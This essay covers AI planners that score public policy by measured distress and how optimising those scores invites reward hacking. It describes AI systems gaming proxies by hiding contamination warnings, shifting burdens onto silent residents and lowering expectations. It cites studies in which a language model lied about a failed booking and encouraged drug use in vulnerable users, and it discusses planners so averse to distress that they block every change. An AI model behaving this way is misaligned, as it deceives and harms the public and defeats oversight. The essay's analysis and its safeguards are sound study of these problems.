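Governments have begun to use language models to help prepare rules. In May 2025 the British government announced that its Consult tool had sorted by theme more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. ProPublica reported in *Government by AI?* (2026) that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Sorting responses can reveal a widely shared worry, but only among people who knew about the consultation and replied. Drafting probably carries a greater risk of omission, because officials who start from a model's text may not think of a group missing from it.

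Existing guidance covers effects on third parties better than emotional effects. The Green Book asks British officials to consider effects on society as a whole, and the American Circular A-4 tells agencies to look beyond a rule's direct costs and benefits. But neither requires an entry for grief or fear, so they are left out unless an analyst, or a model drafting for one, adds them.

A checklist from SCSP, an American think tank, includes a score from 1 to 5 for emotional or psychological injury. The checklist is meant to help regulators identify uses of AI that could do significant harm or good. Most of its examples of this injury concern a system's users or the targets of abuse. The score depends on whether developers have dealt with unwanted uses of the system, not on how many people suffer or how badly. An airport's planning system that wakes a whole suburb while working as intended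 could therefore still score 1.

A more useful form would ask for the number of people in each group and the loss to each of them. A model could fill in a first draft, as in this invented example for the plan to move only some of the rubbish collections to the night:

| Group | People | Loss per person for a year | Total loss (WELLBYs) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents on the night routes | 40,000 | 0.01 points | 400 | Noise studies |
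| Families of the night crews | 1,200 | Not known | Not known | None yet |

At £13,000 per WELLBY, this plan had a net gain of £0.8 million, which would be cancelled if the families lost an average of about 0.05 points each. Before deciding, officials could ask some of the crews and their families whether they would expect a loss that large.

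## What goes wrong when distress becomes a target

Asking the night crews' families how much they would lose gives the planner a number for their distress. A planner rewarded for keeping that number low may lower it without reducing the families' distress, because its score depends on survey answers and complaints, not on how the families feel. Giving distress a very heavy weight could also make the planner reject every change that upsets anybody.

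### Four ways to lower the score and leave the harm

Bad news upsets people, so a planner can improve its score by withholding it. Suppose a water company's planner decides when to warn customers about contamination, and the company rewards it for low worry in a monthly survey. A warning to 100,000 people might lower each person's life satisfaction by 0.02 points for a year, a total loss of 2,000 WELLBYs. Withholding the warning doesn't hurt the planner's survey score, but people who would have switched to bottled water keep drinking from the tap.

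In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task the model had to book tickets, but the booking tool failed, and users tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip.

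A planner can also move burdens onto people who don't answer surveys or complain. Suppose a council's planner must put a waste depot in one of two districts, each with 10,000 residents. In the first, the depot would lower each resident's life satisfaction by 0.1 points for a year, and 60% of residents answer the council's survey. In the second, the homes are closer to the depot, so the loss would be 0.2 points each over the same year, but only 15% answer. The true loss would be 1,000 WELLBYs in the first district and 2,000 in the second. A planner that counts only respondents' losses would record 600 and 300, and so choose the second. Scaling the answers up to each district's full population would correct this, provided that the people who answer resemble those who don't.

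A system can learn such targeting without being programmed to do it. In another task set by Williams and colleagues, as few as 2% of users gave good ratings to a chatbot therapist that encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged such behaviour only in them. The depot's neighbours are silent rather than gullible, but in both cases the system treats people differently according to how their feedback affects its score.

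Surveys taken at particular times favour options whose harms arrive after the survey. A council that surveys residents every spring could cut maintenance on its flood defences and use the money to keep parking charges down. Residents would look happier in each survey until the first flood, which might be ten years away.

Distress also depends on what people expect, and a planner can change that too. Patients who expect to wait six months for a hip operation will be upset if they wait 12. If the hospital tells them to expect 18 months, they will be relieved to have the operation after 12, although they will have been in pain for just as long.

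In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why maximising satisfaction rewards this kind of influence. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one a system shows him scores −100. But it also changes his tastes, so each later one scores +100. A system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Judging everything by Bob's original tastes removes that incentive, but if he already believes the theories, the system will have an incentive to keep feeding them to him. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either rewarded influence that people might not want or was so averse to risk that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice.

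Governments face similar temptations even without AI. Frey and Gallus (2013) argue in *Political economy of happiness* that a government aiming to raise a national happiness index has strong incentives to manipulate it, and many ways to do so.

### Reducing distress honestly

A hospital that correctly tells patients to expect a 12-month wait may upset them. But they can then arrange time off work and help at home, and the hospital can offer physiotherapy while they wait. Notice, explanation and support like this reduce distress by giving people accurate beliefs or making their situation easier.

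One practical test is whether the improvement would last if people found out what the planner had done. Patients would feel cheated if they learned that the hospital had inflated its estimate, but not if it had given them an honest date. The test fails when a planner has changed what people object to. Bob, for example, approves of what the system did to him once he has been converted. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers could fit a case of welcome influence, such as a good education. Since a formula alone isn't always enough to distinguish the two, people have to judge some kinds of influence case by case.

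Designers can still remove the reward for staying silent about contaminated water by applying the earlier rule for a bereaved sister's grief. The planner would record the worry that an accurate warning would cause, whether or not the company sends one.

Explanation and a fair hearing may have value of their own. *Happiness and public policy* (2020) calls this procedural utility, the wellbeing people get from how a decision is made, apart from its result. A planner that scores only results would count a hearing only as a use of time and resources.

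### When optimising a good measure does harm

A survey can track distress well for years and then stop doing so once a planner starts to optimise its results. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true objective in the situations that arise under an existing policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a worse result on the true objective than the existing policy did. In the earlier traffic task, for example, average speed stopped tracking commuting times well once the planner blocked the slip road.

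They also prove a lower limit on how much a new plan improves the true objective:

true gain ≥ (1 / r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here r is the correlation under the existing policy, and both gains are in standard deviations. The last term, χ², measures how far the new plan departs from existing practice. It is zero if the same situations arise equally often, and it grows as the plan brings about situations that used to be rare. Suppose a plan improves the proxy by one standard deviation. If r is 0.8, the formula guarantees a real improvement as long as χ² is below about 2.8, meaning the situations the plan leads to are on average less than 3.8 times as common as before. If r is 0.5, χ² must be below about 1.3. There is no guarantee for a plan that creates situations the existing policy never produced. If the water company has always warned its customers, old surveys can't show how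 well reported worry would track real harm if the company stayed silent.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on the traffic and pandemic simulators that Pan and colleagues had used, and on an insulin treatment simulator. The table shows true scores (higher is better) with the best of several penalties for departing from the existing policy.

| Task | Existing policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on the true objective |
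|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The shape of the measurement errors matters as well as their size. Errors have a heavy tail if extreme ones are much more common than a normal curve would predict. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found that if errors are heavy-tailed and true benefits are limited in size, a planner that keeps only the options with the highest measured scores can make things worse by selecting too strictly. As a rough guide, if scores have a correlation of 0.9 with true benefits, it is unsafe to select fewer than the top 49% of options. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. Normally distributed errors are far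 less dangerous. By the paper's approximation, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 would then stay useful even if the planner picked the highest-scoring option out of 50 billion.

Gaming produces the extreme errors that cause trouble. Suppose a planner scores 1,000 plans whose true benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The survey is exact for 990 of them, but bad news about the other ten is hidden, which adds 1 to each of their scores. Across all the plans, the correlation between score and benefit is about 0.95, yet those ten plans get the ten highest scores. If they are otherwise typical, their average benefit is 0.5, the same as for plans chosen at random. If they are the ten most harmful plans, about which there is the most bad news to hide, the correlation is still about 0.94, but the planner ranks the ten worst plans highest.

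These results mostly assume that the errors are unrelated to the true benefits, which is doubtful when more harmful plans involve more harm that the measure can miss. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops that assumption. If benefits and errors are both normally distributed and benefits vary more than errors, optimising the measure still helps. In a heavy-tailed example where the largest errors occur with the smallest benefits, optimising the measure drives the true benefit towards its minimum.

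Systems that change the people they serve may be especially prone to extreme errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users grew attached to whatever it showed them, and whose designers underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 possible settings, the designers' measure correlated with users' real satisfaction at 0.8. The best setting scored 56,539 for real satisfaction, while the setting that scored highest on the designers' measure scored 986 for real satisfaction. The researchers describe the example as suggestive, not proof that this happens in practice.

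### When every plan upsets someone

Nearly every public plan upsets somebody, so a planner that weights distress heavily enough may leave everything as it is. Suppose a developer wants to build flats. The 2,000 neighbours would each lose 0.05 points for a year, or 100 WELLBYs in total, and the 400 people who moved in would each gain 0.3 points, or 120 in total. Building comes out 20 WELLBYs ahead, but if the designers double the weight on losses, the neighbours' loss counts as 200 and the planner rejects the flats.

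But doing nothing causes distress too. The 400 people may be living in overcrowded homes, and every year without the flats prolongs their unhappiness. If the planner counts each person's 0.3 points as distress caused by not building, it doubles those points as well. Doing nothing then causes 240 points of weighted distress and building causes 200, so the planner chooses to build. The planner should therefore treat doing nothing as another plan and forecast everyone's distress under it over the same period.

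Scoring inaction this way won't always favour change, because some distress comes from change itself. A new bus timetable might cause each passenger 0.1 points of distress in its first year and none afterwards, while the old one causes 0.02 points every year. The old timetable does less harm than the new one over one year, but twice as much over ten.

Language models may also have omission bias, which *CogBias* (2026) defines as judging harmful omissions less harshly than equally harmful actions. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for this bias with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. One question is whether to tell the friend to go ahead, and the other is whether to stop a friend who is about to do it. A model that answers no to both is biased towards inaction rather than either outcome, since the deer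 goes on suffering in the first case and dies in the second.

The models did this in 6% to 55% of pairs. Larger models did it less often than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% in the 8-billion-parameter version and 11% in the 70-billion one. Lee and colleagues had selected dilemmas likely to expose the bias, and none of the eight models tested is among the strongest of late 2026, so today's planners may well do better. Asking models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias, but sometimes pushed them towards acting in both versions of a dilemma. Designers could run a similar check by asking a planner whether to introduce night rubbish collections, and then whether to end them in an otherwise identical city that already has them.

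Weighting distress heavily also favours whoever is best at voicing it. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2018), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, collected comments on housing projects at planning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston. Of these, 63% opposed the project and 14.6% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in the same places had backed a law that promotes affordable housing. Speakers were on average eight years older than other voters, and in the town of Arlington, renters made up 39% of residents but only 22% of speakers. Some voters may support housing in general but object to a particular project, so the gap doesn't show exactly how unrepresentative the speakers were. But people who might have moved in from elsewhere had little chance to speak.

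Objecting is also getting easier. According to eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism*, a British service called Objector uses AI to write objections to planning applications in minutes for £45. If an AI planner measured distress by counting objection letters, the count would partly reflect who had paid for a letter.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Limits on how hard the planner optimises have the best experimental support. In tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, the best penalty prevented reward hacking in all three tasks. It achieved about 84% of the possible improvement over the existing policy in the traffic task and 86% in the insulin task, but only 21% in the pandemic task. However, they chose each penalty's strength using the true score, which real designers can't see.

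The kind of limit matters too. Penalising changes in individual actions gave no improvement with insulin, because slightly smaller doses added up to dangerous glucose levels. Limiting the situations patients ended up in worked much better. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a related weakness in the standard penalty for training language models. If errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can behave normally almost all the time but very occasionally do something that gets an enormous score. This raises its average score without limit, while the penalty stays tiny and the model becomes no more useful. A bounded score, such as life satisfaction from 0 to 10, prevents this extreme failure, but the 1,000 plans above show that bounded scores can fail too.

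A simpler limit is to choose at random among the best tenth of plans. In that example, the top 100 would include all ten plans that hide bad news, but the average benefit would be about 0.91 instead of 0.5. Even if those ten were the most harmful plans, the average would still be about 0.86 instead of almost nothing.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and have the planner prepare for the worst true objective consistent with an assumed correlation between that objective and the proxy. This improved worst-case results, but somebody has to guess the correlation, and the values that worked best ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They also warn that allowing for too many possible objectives makes the planner overcautious. Penalties for leaving existing practice have a similar drawback. They reduce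 gaming by favouring the status quo, so a city whose present policy already does a lot of harm should be wary of a strong penalty.

Using several measures can reveal that a planner is withholding news. If the water company's planner were also scored on stomach complaints and on how many customers knew about the contamination, silence would improve its distress score but worsen the other two. This works only when the measures have different weaknesses. Liu and colleagues found that combining several learned scoring models into an ensemble brought only a limited improvement in language-model training. Questions in the same survey could likewise share errors.

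If a body that the planner can't influence measures distress, the planner can't choose the questions, sample or dates. A statistics office can follow up with people who don't reply, and unpredictable survey dates make it harder to time harms around them. But the planner can still withhold news or lower expectations, and people will then answer honestly based on what they have been led to believe. The argument for an independent body rests mostly on incentives and hasn't been tested directly on AI planners. The closest evidence is discouraging. When Williams and colleagues used a separate model to filter bad conversations out of the training data, it helped in some tasks, but in others the trained model learned subtler manipulation.

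Publishing the weights lets people challenge a value judgement that designers might otherwise hide in code, but it also lets them work out how much an exaggerated answer is worth. At £13,000 per WELLBY, a plan that saves £1 million fails if 77 people each falsely report a one-point loss lasting a year. *Happiness and Public Policies* (2022) predicts such strategic answers once a happiness index becomes an official goal. Publishing the weights but drawing the survey sample at random would make it harder for a small group to coordinate false answers. There seems to be little evidence on how well either measure works for a planner.

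Consultation can reveal a harm that nobody had thought to measure, as the Boston protests did. It is much worse at showing how large the harm is, because the people who attend are unrepresentative. Cuttner, Hubert and Montagnes argue from a formal model that a developer can still learn enough about opponents from an unrepresentative meeting to reach an efficient compromise. Officials could therefore use meetings to identify possible harms, and a random sample that includes people on the housing waiting list to estimate how serious they are.

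Follow-up surveys can detect harms that arrive late if the surveys continue long enough and officials compare the results with a forecast recorded before the decision. If the planner predicted a loss of 0.05 points and a survey three years later finds 0.15, its other forecasts need correcting. Detecting small losses requires huge samples, so the comparison works best when officials pool many similar plans. Scoring the forecasts also changes them, and *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) derives how far reports shift once the scoring rule is known. A planner penalised only for underestimating distress could predict severe distress from every plan and recommend none. Penalising overestimates equally would remove that incentive.
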